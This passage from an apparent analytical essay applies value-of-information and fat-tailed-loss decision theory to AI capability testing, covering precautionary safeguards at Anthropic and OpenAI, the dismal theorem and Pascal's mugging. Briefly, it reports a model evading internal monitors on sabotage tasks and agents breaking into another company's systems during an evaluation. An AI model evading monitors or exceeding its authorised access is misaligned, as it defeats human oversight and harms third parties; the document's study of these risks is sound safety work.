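At a loss of $1 quadrillion, evaluators who are sure of the 5% rate should make 393 attempts, saving nearly all of the $0.9 billion, while those who treat all rates as equally likely should make none. In the last row, even free tests would be useless above $19 billion, because the residual probability never falls much below 5%. AISI's cybersecurity figures pointed, very roughly, to a tail like the one with a = 0.1, which puts the limit at a serious loss, but one far short of the end of the world.

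If attackers give up after 1,000 attempts, as in the cube-root case, fewer missed capabilities do harm, and the limit for a uniform rate rises about sixtyfold. The limit also grows with the square of K, the cost of safeguards. If safeguards cost $10 million instead of $1 billion, it falls from $225 trillion to $22.5 billion, so cheaper safeguards make testing pointless at much smaller losses.

The one-more-attempt rule also fails once this new option is available. At a loss of $1 trillion, release is acceptable only when the probability is below 0.1%, and precaution is still the better choice after each of the first 110 failures. An evaluator who considers only whether the next attempt could change the decision will therefore never start, even though the full search of 3,330 attempts would save $840 million on average. Because the problem is no longer monotone, evaluators have to estimate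 the value of the whole search before they begin.

This is a known result in economics, from Radner and Stiglitz (1984). Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains that when one action is clearly best under the prior, information that hardly changes the prior is worthless. He also proves that the first small amount of information always has some value if one measures information in a natural way and can choose the most useful kind of test. For a developer already taking precautions, that would be a test that occasionally proves a model safe. A test with a 1% chance of clearing a harmless model would be worth $9 million however large the loss. Capability elicitation can't prove a model safe, because its only conclusive result is that the model is dangerous.

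### What developers have assumed without proof

Anthropic took precautions of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's decision, made after its previous model, to protect the next one more strongly even if it had not yet shown that this was necessary. The concern was that a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Tests then showed that Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor at some related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the stricter ASL-3 standard, so the company assumed it did.

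The protections included filters that block a narrow range of material about biological weapons, and more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic expected the filters to stop some legitimate requests and to add "moderate" computing costs. It also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security overall, not just on the new measures. It kept evaluating the model and reserved the right to return to the lower standard.

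OpenAI made a similar assumption in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software, as having "High" biological capability. The threshold for High is meaningful help for a novice in causing severe biological harm, and the test results were mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than o3 on a set of virology questions that o3 usually failed, and outside experts judged that its mistakes could still set back a semi-experienced person by months. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI reasoned that earlier models were already close and that a series of small improvements could be enough to cross it.

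The system card does not quantify the downsides of this decision. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing prompts that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging others for expert review. OpenAI was still applying the High biological safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex seven months later.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main cyber benchmarks. On one of them, it succeeded in 80% of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability, and there was evidence against that rating: the model solved none of the problems in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular.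 OpenAI still assumed that the model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious vulnerabilities. It therefore required some users to verify their identity and sent some risky requests to a weaker model. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI predicts that these measures will affect only a very small portion of traffic. Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* reports that OpenAI also held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale.

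The most burdensome precautions so far concerned GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. A model reaches this level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published eleven days later, described "great cost and delays", a two-week pause in some training, and monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. The Astra precaution does not account for all of these burdens, because OpenAI was also responding to a July incident in which its agents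 broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

In this case, the assumption turned out to be correct. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in further tests the model turned previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser into a working attack, and that OpenAI now considered the model Critical. The company released it two days later with safeguards and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

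None of these developers is known to have based its decision on an expected-loss calculation. "Cannot rule out" leaves open whether the probability is 60% or one in a thousand, and the two call for the same response only if the loss is large enough compared with K. Taken literally, the phrase would apply to nearly every model and every danger, because a failed search proves so little. Yet Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need its next, stricter standard, and OpenAI ruled out High capability for self-improvement in GPT-5.3-Codex. Both companies must be using some probability below which they dismiss a danger, but neither gives a number. Medicine offers limited help in choosing one, since *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that doctors have no agreed method for setting the treatment threshold, despite several attempts to measure it.

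The cost figures are too incomplete to show whether $1 billion is realistic. A 20% overhead comes to $1 billion only if the monitored computation costs $5 billion, so safeguards for a single model could easily cost less. Withholding a leading model for months, however, could cost far more.

### When safeguards fail or false alarms do serious harm

Precautions can fail, although the example assumed that they always work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Suppose precautions fail with probability s, so that taking them with a dangerous model has an expected cost of K + sL. Without information, a developer that takes precautions expects to pay K + πsL. With perfect information, it expects to pay π(K + sL). The difference is still (1 − π)K, because the expected loss from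 failed precautions is πsL in both cases. If safeguards fail 10% of the time and the possible loss is $1 quadrillion, the remaining expected loss is $10 trillion. Knowing that the model is dangerous would not reduce that loss, so the developer should spend money on better safeguards instead.

This result assumes that safeguards fail equally often whether or not the developer knows what the model can do, which is often false. Anthropic's filters, for example, initially covered only biological weapons, so they would do little against a dangerous capability in another field. If finding the capability cut the failure rate from 10% to 5%, perfect information would be worth another 0.1 × 0.05 × L, which is $5 trillion at a loss of $1 quadrillion. With a uniform detection rate, the evaluators should then make about 23,600 attempts, even though the model will get safeguards whatever they find. The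 required effort again grows with the loss, and neither the $0.9 billion limit nor the limit of 100,000 attempts applies. This is the most serious weakness in the argument for precaution without testing, and it probably explains part of the value of OpenAI's continued tests on Astra. It matters less if the developer withholds the model completely, because that requires no knowledge of the particular danger, although theft or an accident inside the company could still cause the loss.

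The bound is also of little use if a false alarm is a disaster. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with suspected lung cancer, where they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy. Withholding an AI model could resemble giving chemotherapy if the model would have prevented deaths, or if a less careful competitor's model takes its place. Suppose withholding a harmless model creates a 1% chance that a competitor's unprotected model causes a loss of $1 quadrillion. The false-alarm cost then rises to about $10 trillion and the bound to $9 trillion. At a loss of $1 quadrillion, the evaluators should go back to about 105,000 attempts.

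OpenAI expects powerful cybersecurity capabilities to spread rapidly and wants defenders to find weaknesses before attackers do. This is a good argument against withholding a capable model from defenders, but it is less relevant to the value of testing. The bound includes only the loss from taking precautions with a harmless model, and a model too weak to attack well-defended systems is probably also too weak to help their defenders much. The argument against delay is stronger in fields where the benefits do not depend on the dangerous capability, as with a medical model that might or might not also help with weapons. Precaution also prevents less of the harm if a competitor will soon release the same capability without safeguards.

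Those who worry more about release can reply that precautions are easier to undo. Anthropic could return Opus 4 to the lower standard, but nobody can recall published weights or reverse a pandemic. A developer also has a financial interest in overestimating the losses from delay, and it can usually reduce those losses by safeguarding a model instead of withholding it. Fortune quoted an OpenAI researcher who could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but who thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, also praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence. But this argument holds only if the developer actually takes the precautions. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review of the launch, criticised OpenAI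 for not making clear whether it claimed to have the security controls that its own High classification requires.

For narrow safeguards that leave most users unaffected, K is modest and there is a strong case for applying them without further elicitation, provided that they do not depend on what the search would have found. For withholding a widely useful model, K may be so large and uncertain that the bound hardly limits the search. If nobody can set a maximum for the harm from release or for the harm from delay, it may be impossible to rank the two by expected loss.

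## When the loss has no upper limit

The running example treats the loss as a single known number. But nobody knows how much harm a missed capability would cause, and for some dangers nobody can name a worst case. An engineered pandemic or a self-copying program could always do a little more damage than the plan allowed for. The stopping rule can still work in these cases, because it needs only the average loss, which can be finite even when the loss has no maximum.

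### From a finite average to none

Suppose a missed capability costs at least $1 billion, and the chance that it costs more than x billion dollars is 1/x^α. This is a power law, the standard example of a fat tail. The tail index, α, determines how quickly large losses become rare. The chance of a loss above $10 billion is 1 in 100 if α is 2, and 1 in 10 if α is 1. The average loss is α/(α − 1) billion dollars if α is greater than 1. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, even though every possible loss is finite.

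As before, the developer releases the model if the search finds nothing, and the evaluators treat all detection rates as equally likely. A loss of exactly $1 billion required 104 attempts. With a tail index of 3, the average loss is $1.5 billion and the evaluators need 128 attempts. An index of 1.5 gives an average loss of $3 billion and 182 attempts, 1.1 gives $11 billion and 349, and 1.01 gives $101 billion and 1,058. At an index of 1, the average loss is infinite, so the search never ends.

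The variance, which measures how widely losses spread around their average, is already infinite when α is 2 or less. The rule doesn't use the variance, so the attempt counts stay finite, but an infinite variance makes the average very hard to estimate. When α is 1.1, half of the $11 billion average comes from losses above $1 trillion, which happen about once in 2,000 cases. Someone who estimated the average from 300 past incidents would probably see none of these losses and get about half the true figure.

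Some people might instead count a single outcome, such as human extinction, as infinitely bad. If that outcome has any probability above zero, the expected loss is infinite, however thin the tail of the other losses.

### No find good enough to stop

Evaluators sometimes know that a model is dangerous and want to find the worst thing it can do. Suppose only the worst find counts, because the developer will design its safeguards around it. Let X be the loss that safeguards designed around a given find would prevent. Each attempt costs c and draws an independent X from the same distribution. Statisticians call this the house-hunting problem, or the problem of selling an asset. The textbook chapter *Applications. Markov Models* solves it as follows.

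Let V be the expected value of searching in the best possible way, after subtracting the cost. Someone who has just found x can stop and keep x, or continue. Continuing is just like starting again, because past costs are gone and the distribution has not changed, so it is worth V. The searcher should therefore stop when x is at least V. Before any attempt, the search is worth the average of the better of these two options, minus the cost of the attempt:

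V = E max(X, V) − c.

Subtracting V from both sides gives the threshold equation,

E(X − V)⁺ = c,

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The left side is the average amount by which the next find beats the threshold. If it exceeds c, the threshold is too low. The same threshold applies if the searcher can go back to an earlier find, as evaluators can.

For a power law with a minimum of x₀, the solution is V = x₀ × [x₀/((α − 1)c)]^(1/(α − 1)), as long as V is at least x₀. The following figures assume that every find is worth at least $100,000 and an attempt costs $10,000.

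| Tail index | Find that justifies stopping | Average number of attempts | Average cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $224,000 | 11 | $112,000 |
| 2 | $1 million | 100 | $1 million |
| 1.5 | $40 million | 8,000 | $80 million |
| 1.1 | $10²⁵ | 10²² | $10²⁶ |
| 1 or less | None | No limit | No limit |

In the last row, X has an infinite average. Subtracting any finite V leaves the left side of the equation infinite, so no V can bring it down to c. Whatever the evaluators have found, the average improvement from another attempt is infinite, so under the rule they never stop. The rule is already useless at 1.1, where its exact solution would cost far more than the world can produce.

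When the index is above 1 but no higher than 2, the average is finite, the variance is infinite, and the equation still has a solution. Ferguson and Klass (2010), in *House-Hunting Without Second Moments*, asked whether the threshold rule is then still the best of all stopping rules. It still earns V on average. But for every distribution of this kind, they construct another rule that is certain to stop eventually and accepts a find only if it exceeds a minimum that rises with each attempt. That rule's expected gains and its expected losses from long searches are both infinite, so its expected payoff is undefined and can't be compared with V.

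The statistician Herbert Robbins had avoided the problem in 1970 by considering only rules whose expected losses are finite. Ferguson and Klass object that this seems to rank any rule with a defined average, however bad, above any rule without one. They propose to redefine expectation using the running average of a rule's results over many independent runs. If that average settles on a number, or tends towards plus or minus infinity, the limit is the rule's extended expectation. By this measure the threshold rule is the best. Every other rule either has an ordinary average no higher than V or has an average loss per run that grows without limit as the runs accumulate.

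They also describe how evaluating a search stage by stage can mislead. When X only barely has a finite average, there is a rule whose expected payoffs at each stage add up to plus infinity, even though its average result over repeated use falls towards minus infinity.

In the running example, unlike in house-hunting, the distribution changes between attempts, because most attempts find nothing and each failure lowers the residual probability p. Another attempt is worth p × d × E(L), the earlier formula with the average loss in place of L. Failures never reduce p to zero, so if E(L) is infinite, every attempt has infinite value and the search still never ends.

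The undefined payoffs do not carry over so easily, because attempts and disasters both count as costs. The total is therefore never negative, and its expectation is always defined, though it may be infinite. *Applications. Markov Models* uses the same fact to prove that a best rule exists for testing one hypothesis against another when each mistake has a known, finite cost. An infinite variance is therefore harmless in the running example. It would matter if releasing the model could also bring benefits with no upper limit, such as preventing some other catastrophe, because the expected costs and the expected benefits could then both be infinite.

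### When every option looks infinitely bad

The best-known case of finite outcomes with an infinite average is a coin game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli discovered the problem, and Daniel Bernoulli published it in the proceedings of the St. Petersburg Academy in 1738. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gets $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected payoff (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), so the total is infinite. Someone who judges the game by its expected payoff should therefore pay any finite price to play, but the philosopher Ian Hacking thought few people would pay even $25.

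Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that it is a mistake to call the St. Petersburg game infinitely valuable. The game is worth more than any finite sum, because a version that ends after n tosses is already worth n dollars. But it always pays a finite sum, so anyone who owned something better than every finite sum would lose by swapping it for a ticket. No certain good, whatever its value, would therefore be a fair price. By the same reasoning, a St. Petersburg disaster, in which the payouts are losses, is worse than any certain finite loss but not as bad as a certain infinite one.

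An evaluator runs into trouble when several options have infinite expected losses. Suppose that a missed capability causes losses with a tail index of 1, so releasing the model without tests has an infinite expected loss. If all detection rates were equally likely at the start, then after 1,000 failed attempts the probability that the model has the capability is about 1 in 9,000, but the expected loss is still infinite. Under standard decision theory, an option is permissible unless another has a higher expected utility. No testing plan does better than release without tests, so that release is permissible.

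The one-more-attempt rule gives the opposite answer because it assigns infinite value to every attempt. The answers differ because the rule starts by calculating what an attempt would change, whereas comparing totals means adding everything up first and then looking for a difference between two infinities.

Precautions that are certain to work avoid this problem because their expected loss is finite. But if they have any chance of failing to prevent the unbounded loss, even one in a trillion, their expected loss is also infinite, so the theory ranks the most careful developer and the most reckless one equally.

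Pascal's wager has the same defect. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers, since any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite loss. But a person who decides to believe only if a coin lands heads also has some chance of the infinite reward, and so does someone who plans to ignore the question but might be converted by accident. Any chance multiplied by infinity is infinite, so all these plans have the same expected reward. Expected loss likewise can't guide an evaluator who counts extinction as an infinite loss, because a 50% chance of extinction and a one-in-a-billion chance have the same expected loss.

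Russell and Isaacs blame the arithmetic, which has only one positive infinity and so assigns the same value to a certain infinite good and a chance of one. They describe a person for whom a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. She prefers whichever plan makes the aquarium more likely, and considers the park only to break a tie. An evaluator could likewise compare probabilities of extinction and consider money only when they are equal. This ranks the options sensibly, but the search would never end, because every attempt lowers the probability a little and no amount of money can outweigh that. The evaluator would also have to spend the money on whatever reduced the chance of extinction most, which might have nothing to do with testing.

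### Comparing options by their differences

The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed a repair for options whose outcomes are all finite. His relative expectation theory calculates, for each possible state of the world, how much better one option turns out than the other, and averages those differences. In symbols, the advantage of act A over act B is

Σ P(s) × [u(A, s) − u(B, s)],

where s runs over the states, P(s) is the probability of a state and u is utility. Take a second coin game, the Petrograd game, which always pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game on the same tosses. Both have infinite expected payoffs, so standard theory has no preference between them, but the average difference is exactly 1, in favour of Petrograd.

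For the evaluator, this method supports the one-more-attempt rule. In states where the next attempt would reveal the capability, making it avoids the whole loss, and in all others it costs $10,000. The average difference is infinite in favour of testing. The method therefore ranks 1,001 attempts above 1,000 and imperfect precautions above release, and it removes the absurd permission to release without testing. But it gives no stopping point, because it ranks each additional attempt above stopping.

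In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Meacham sets out three limits of the method. The method requires that the choice of act does not change the probabilities of the states, and fine-tuning can violate this condition.

The method also requires both options' outcomes to depend on the same events. In the Pasadena game, the payoffs alternate between gains and losses, which contribute 1, −½, ⅓, −¼ and so on to the average. Rearranging that series changes its sum, so the game has no well-defined expected utility. The Altadena game pays one unit more in every case. If both games use the same coin, relative expectation correctly ranks Altadena higher. If they use different coins, the positive and negative differences each add up to infinity and the theory can't rank the games, although each game's odds are unchanged. The third limit is that the theory can't compare the Pasadena game with not playing,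 because the sum of the differences again depends on their order. Meacham admits that the right answer in this case is unclear.

Comparing release with delay is like the game with two coins. A company that releases its model risks damage from a capability its tests missed, while a company that waits risks damage from a competitor's unsafe model. These are different events, and each may have an infinite expected loss. If both do, the average difference in loss is undefined, because release is vastly worse in some states and delay is in others.

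Meacham proposes to ignore which state produces which outcome, and instead to line up each act's outcomes from worst to best and compare them at matching points of the two distributions. This gives the expected advantage of 1 for Altadena even when the games use different coins, and it also works when acts change the probabilities of states. The method can also rank release and delay, sometimes very reasonably. If the size of a loss has the same distribution after either act, but the chance of a loss is 1% after release and 2% after delay, the method ranks release higher.

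When the tails differ, though, the answer depends on the tails alone. Suppose losses have a tail index of 0.8 after release and 0.9 after delay. Far enough into the tails, losses after release are larger than losses after delay at every matching percentile, and the total difference is infinite. Delay is then better even if the chance of a loss is one in a million after release and 50% after delay. Swapping the two indices reverses the recommendation, and nobody could measure either index well enough to justify such a decision.

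### Paying not to know

A theorem guarantees that free information never reduces the expected utility of a decision, provided expected utilities are finite. Russell and Isaacs show what can happen when they are not. In their example, Lin, who values gambles by their average payout, owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. A stranger has a ticket for another such game, played with a different coin. He plans to visit Lin, tell her what her ticket has won, and offer to exchange tickets if she pays him $100.

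Lin can predict that she will make the exchange. Whatever he tells her, her ticket will have won a finite amount, and she would rather have an unplayed ticket, even after paying $100 for it. Before the visit, however, both tickets look equally good to her, and she doesn't want to pay $100 for nothing. She therefore pays $50 to prevent the visit. If she had let him come and then refused the exchange, she would have been $50 better off however the coins landed.

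The same thing can happen with losses. Suppose a developer must deploy either model A or model B, whose losses are independent and have the same infinite expected value. A costs $100 million more to run, so the developer prefers B. An evaluator offers to find out how much damage A would do. Any answer will be finite, even if it is $1 quadrillion, and so better than B's infinite expected loss. The developer therefore knows in advance that hearing the answer will make it switch to A. Because it currently considers that switch a waste of $100 million, it would pay $50 million not to hear the answer.

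This reversal requires a question with infinitely many possible answers. An ordinary elicitation attempt does not cause it, because the attempt can only succeed or fail. The reversal can arise when testers try to measure how severe a capability could be on an unbounded scale. Russell and Isaacs add that questions with infinitely many possible answers are normal, since nobody has a finite list of everything they might see when they look out of a window.

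Some philosophers reply that Lin makes no mistake at any single moment, and that no standard of rationality applies to a series of choices over time. Russell and Isaacs point out that this reply would also excuse people who violate standard decision theory in problems with finitely many outcomes, where many theorists treat the same pattern as a sign of irrationality. They conclude that preferences like Lin's are at fault. Bounded utility would rule out such preferences, but Russell and Isaacs argue that a weaker condition is enough.

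Bounding utility does not prevent every case of this kind. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld assume bounded utility and still find people who would pay to avoid free information. The cause is their probabilities. Some start from an improper prior, a set of weights that is not a true probability distribution because its total is infinite. Others have probabilities that are only finitely additive, which means the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities need not add up to the probability that one of them is true.

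A small bet illustrates the second case. Someone holds a ticket that pays $1 if the first of two whole numbers is larger than the second, and thinks each could equally be any whole number. Each number then has probability zero, although some number is certain to come up. By symmetry, the ticket seems worth 50 cents. But whatever the first number is, only finitely many numbers are smaller, and their total probability is zero. Once the holder learns the first number, the ticket therefore looks worthless. If someone has offered 10 cents for it, the holder will keep it without looking but will certainly sell it after looking. The holder should therefore pay up to 40 cents not to look, even though the ticket can never pay more than $1.

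### Why more data may not thin the tail

Statisticians often use improper priors to represent ignorance, and one appears in the most influential economic argument about catastrophes without limits. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that learning from a finite amount of data can leave so much probability on extreme outcomes that standard cost-benefit analysis breaks down. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

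Weitzman compares present consumption with consumption about two centuries later, after subtracting climate damage. C is future consumption as a multiple of today's, and Y is its natural logarithm. An additional unit of consumption is worth more to people who have little, so Weitzman makes its value proportional to C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. The amount people should give up today for one guaranteed unit in the future is then proportional to the average of e^(−ηY).

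If Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean and spread, that average is finite. Very low values of Y make an additional unit enormously valuable, but their probability shrinks even faster. Weitzman then assumes that nobody knows the spread and that people must estimate it from n past observations. They start from an improper prior that favours no particular scale, and update it using Bayes' theorem. The probability density of the next value of Y is then proportional to

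[1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n + b)/2),

where μ is the mean, v is the variance of the observations and b reflects the strength of the prior. This is a Student-t distribution. Its tail is a power law, because it averages over many possible spreads, including some very large ones. As y falls towards minus infinity, the density shrinks only as a power of y while e^(−ηy) grows exponentially, so the average is infinite.

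More data make the power law steeper, but it remains a power law for any finite n, and exponential growth eventually overtakes every power law. Weitzman therefore rejects the usual advice to set aside tiny, speculative probabilities until science has made them more precise. In his model, the vaguer the probability of an extreme event, the more that event matters to the decision, other things being equal.

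For climate change, he averaged the findings of 22 studies and allowed for greenhouse gases that warming itself would release. He estimated a 5% chance of more than 10 °C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, and called these estimates extremely crude. They do not prove that the tail is fat enough for the theorem to apply, because that depends on the mathematical assumptions.

The infinity comes from outcomes in which world consumption is almost zero. With 50 observations, a standard deviation of 1, a mean of zero, b = 1 and η = 2, the contribution to the average first rises as consumption falls, then shrinks. It starts to grow without limit only when world consumption drops below about a ten-billionth of today's level, which is less than one average person now consumes. With 500 observations, that point moves to about 10⁻¹⁰⁸ of today's consumption, so more data push the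 problem to even more absurdly low levels without removing it.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, criticised this feature in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He points out that Weitzman's utility function falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Suppose an asteroid has a tiny chance of destroying life on Earth, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under this function, people should pay even if the probability were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept small risks of death when prevention is ruinously expensive, and Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Weitzman also puts a finite value on avoiding the end of civilisation in his model, but he stresses that this value, which is presumably huge and very uncertain, may determine the whole result.

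Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail alone does not guarantee an infinite expected loss. In a simplified version, the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to c^j, and utility is proportional to −c^(1 − η). Expected utility is finite only if 2 + j is greater than η. It is finite with η = 2.5 and j = 1.5, but not with η = 3.5 and j = 1. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on both how fat the tail is and how strongly people dislike risk.

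To find out how much the tail matters in practice, he suggests ignoring events rarer than some cutoff, and then moving the cutoff outwards. His example is a rule about how far from an earthquake fault people may build. If the best distance soon stops changing, the extreme tail hardly matters, but if it keeps growing there is no best policy. Applied to the power-law losses at the start of this section, with a minimum of $1 billion, the test gives these averages:

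| Losses ignored | Average, tail index 1.5 | Average, tail index 1.1 | Average, tail index 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer than 1 in 1,000 | $2.7 billion | $5.1 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Rarer than 1 in 1 million | $2.97 billion | $7.9 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Rarer than 1 in 1 billion | $3.00 billion | $9.3 billion | $20.7 billion |
| None | $3 billion | $11 billion | No finite average |

At an index of 1, the average grows without limit, but slowly. Under the uniform detection rate, the three cutoffs require 276, 391 and 479 attempts. With an index of 0.5, however, moving the cutoff from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million raises the average from $1 trillion to $1 quadrillion and raises the required effort from about 3,300 attempts to 105,000. Two infinite averages can therefore have very different practical consequences.

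Nordhaus also objects that the theorem contains no policy. An expected loss may be infinite while the difference between two policies is finite, or zero. If nobody can stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect how much to spend on deflection, however bad they would be. The same reasoning motivates relative expectation, but it does not help the evaluators in the running example much, because an attempt that reveals the capability prevents the largest losses as well as the small ones.

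Nordhaus tested whether real tails are fat enough for the theorem to apply by comparing its requirements with two databases of past collapses in consumption. He found that the tail did not appear fat enough. He also argued that evidence from the Earth's past climates puts a secure, though fairly high, upper bound on how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases. He concluded that nobody had yet found a real case where the theorem applies, but that economists should keep looking.

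The historical record is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes only disasters that left people alive to record them and because tail indices are hard to estimate. For a pure power law with tail index α, the standard error of the usual estimate is about α/√m for m disasters. With 100 disasters and an estimate of 1.1, the true index could easily be 0.9 or 1.3, so the data would not show whether the average loss is finite. Separating 1.1 from 1 by two standard errors would take nearly 500 disasters.

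Weitzman's model also has only two periods, so nobody can learn and adjust. *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed risk* (In Chang Hwang, Frédéric Reynès and Richard Tol, 2017) models a decision maker who updates beliefs from temperature records in each period and then sets policy again. The decision maker still cut emissions more under fat-tailed uncertainty than under thin-tailed uncertainty. But one who expected to learn made smaller cuts than one who did not, because later policy could respond to new records.

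### What carries over to capability testing

Weitzman's premise of scarce data applies even more strongly to AI. Climate scientists can study past climates, but evaluators have no record of disasters caused by missed capabilities from which to estimate a tail index, so any tail they assume comes mainly from their prior. Most elicitation does not supply the missing data, because a failed attempt to elicit a capability provides evidence about whether the capability exists but almost none about how much damage it would do.

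Weitzman's utility function fits the running example less well. The example measures losses in dollars and weights every dollar equally, so nothing in it becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. If the dollar loss itself had the Student-t tail from his model, with b = 1, two observations would be enough to solve the problem by making the average loss finite.

The theorem becomes relevant again if losses grow exponentially with something uncertain. An infection or a self-copying program may double at regular intervals until somebody stops it, so the damage grows exponentially with the delay. If the delay has a power-law tail, the average loss is infinite for the same reason as in Weitzman's model, and no finite number of observed delays would change this. Real growth must end when it runs out of people or computers. Including those limits makes the average finite, but the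 number of attempts then depends on how high the limits are.

Whether a developer can rely on later evidence depends on how it releases the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, the climate result gives it some reason to take lighter precautions at first, provided that the first sign of danger is not the catastrophe itself. A developer that publishes the weights cannot act on what it learns afterwards, so the prospect of later evidence is no reason to stop testing sooner.

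## Pascal's mugging and the case for and against fanaticism

A finite expected loss can still come almost entirely from an outcome that will almost certainly never happen. An evaluator who acts on it may keep running attempts that have a one-in-a-billion chance of helping. Philosophers discuss this problem through Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and offers no reason to comply except a claim that the stakes are enormous. They disagree about whether handing over the money is a mistake.

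### A threat made of large numbers

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. The threat is surely false, but the number takes only a few symbols to write. On a common formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis's prior probability is higher the shorter the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding an arrow therefore makes the threat vastly larger but only slightly less probable.

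In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Blaise Pascal a deal for his wallet. Pascal values the money in it at one happy day of life. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

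The infinite reward in Pascal's wager makes expected values useless for comparing plans, and rival gods can cancel each other out. Bostrom's mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite", so expected values can still be used to compare plans. Opposing possibilities then cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. Yudkowsky warns that if they don't, tiny differences between tiny probabilities will determine every decision.

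### How a search turns into a mugging

A search that starts from a 10% risk isn't a Pascal's mugging. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects to the popular use of the name for any argument that combines low probabilities with huge stakes, and 10% isn't low. But as attempts fail, the evaluators are paying for less and less likely benefits. After 676 failures with a known detection rate of 5% per attempt, the residual probability is down to one in 10 quadrillion, the credence that Pascal gives the mugger. Even then, the one-more-attempt rule calls for another attempt if the loss exceeds $2 × 10²¹.

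Suppose all detection rates are equally likely and the loss is $1 quadrillion. The search then ends after 105,000 failures, when the residual probability is still about one in a million but the chance that one more attempt averts the loss is only 1 in 100 billion. At the stopping point, this chance is about c/L whatever the detection rates are, because the rule ends the search when the chance multiplied by the loss L equals the cost c of another attempt.

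Evaluators usually have several dangers to look for, and then the most extreme one can take the whole budget. Suppose they have this list:

| Capability | Probability | Loss if missed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating ordinary cyberattacks | 10% | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Helping to make a pandemic pathogen | 1% | $10 trillion | $100 billion |
| The worst thing anyone on the team can imagine | 1 in a billion | $10²⁴ | $1 quadrillion |

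Each attempt looks for one capability, the detection rates are uniform, and the evaluators always choose the attempt with the largest expected saving. They will make about 4,500 attempts, costing $45 million, before they first look for the cyberattack capability. Only 44 of those attempts will concern the pathogen. If someone raises the imagined worst loss a millionfold, with no new evidence and no change in its probability, the number of attempts rises to about 4.5 million. Whoever lists the most extreme loss therefore controls the budget, just as Pascal's mugger gets money by promising a large enough payoff.

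### What fanaticism says exactly

Fanaticism is the view that a large enough payoff can always make a gamble better than a certain gain, however small the chance of winning. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the claim that, for every probability ε above zero and every finite value v, there is some finite value V such that getting V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

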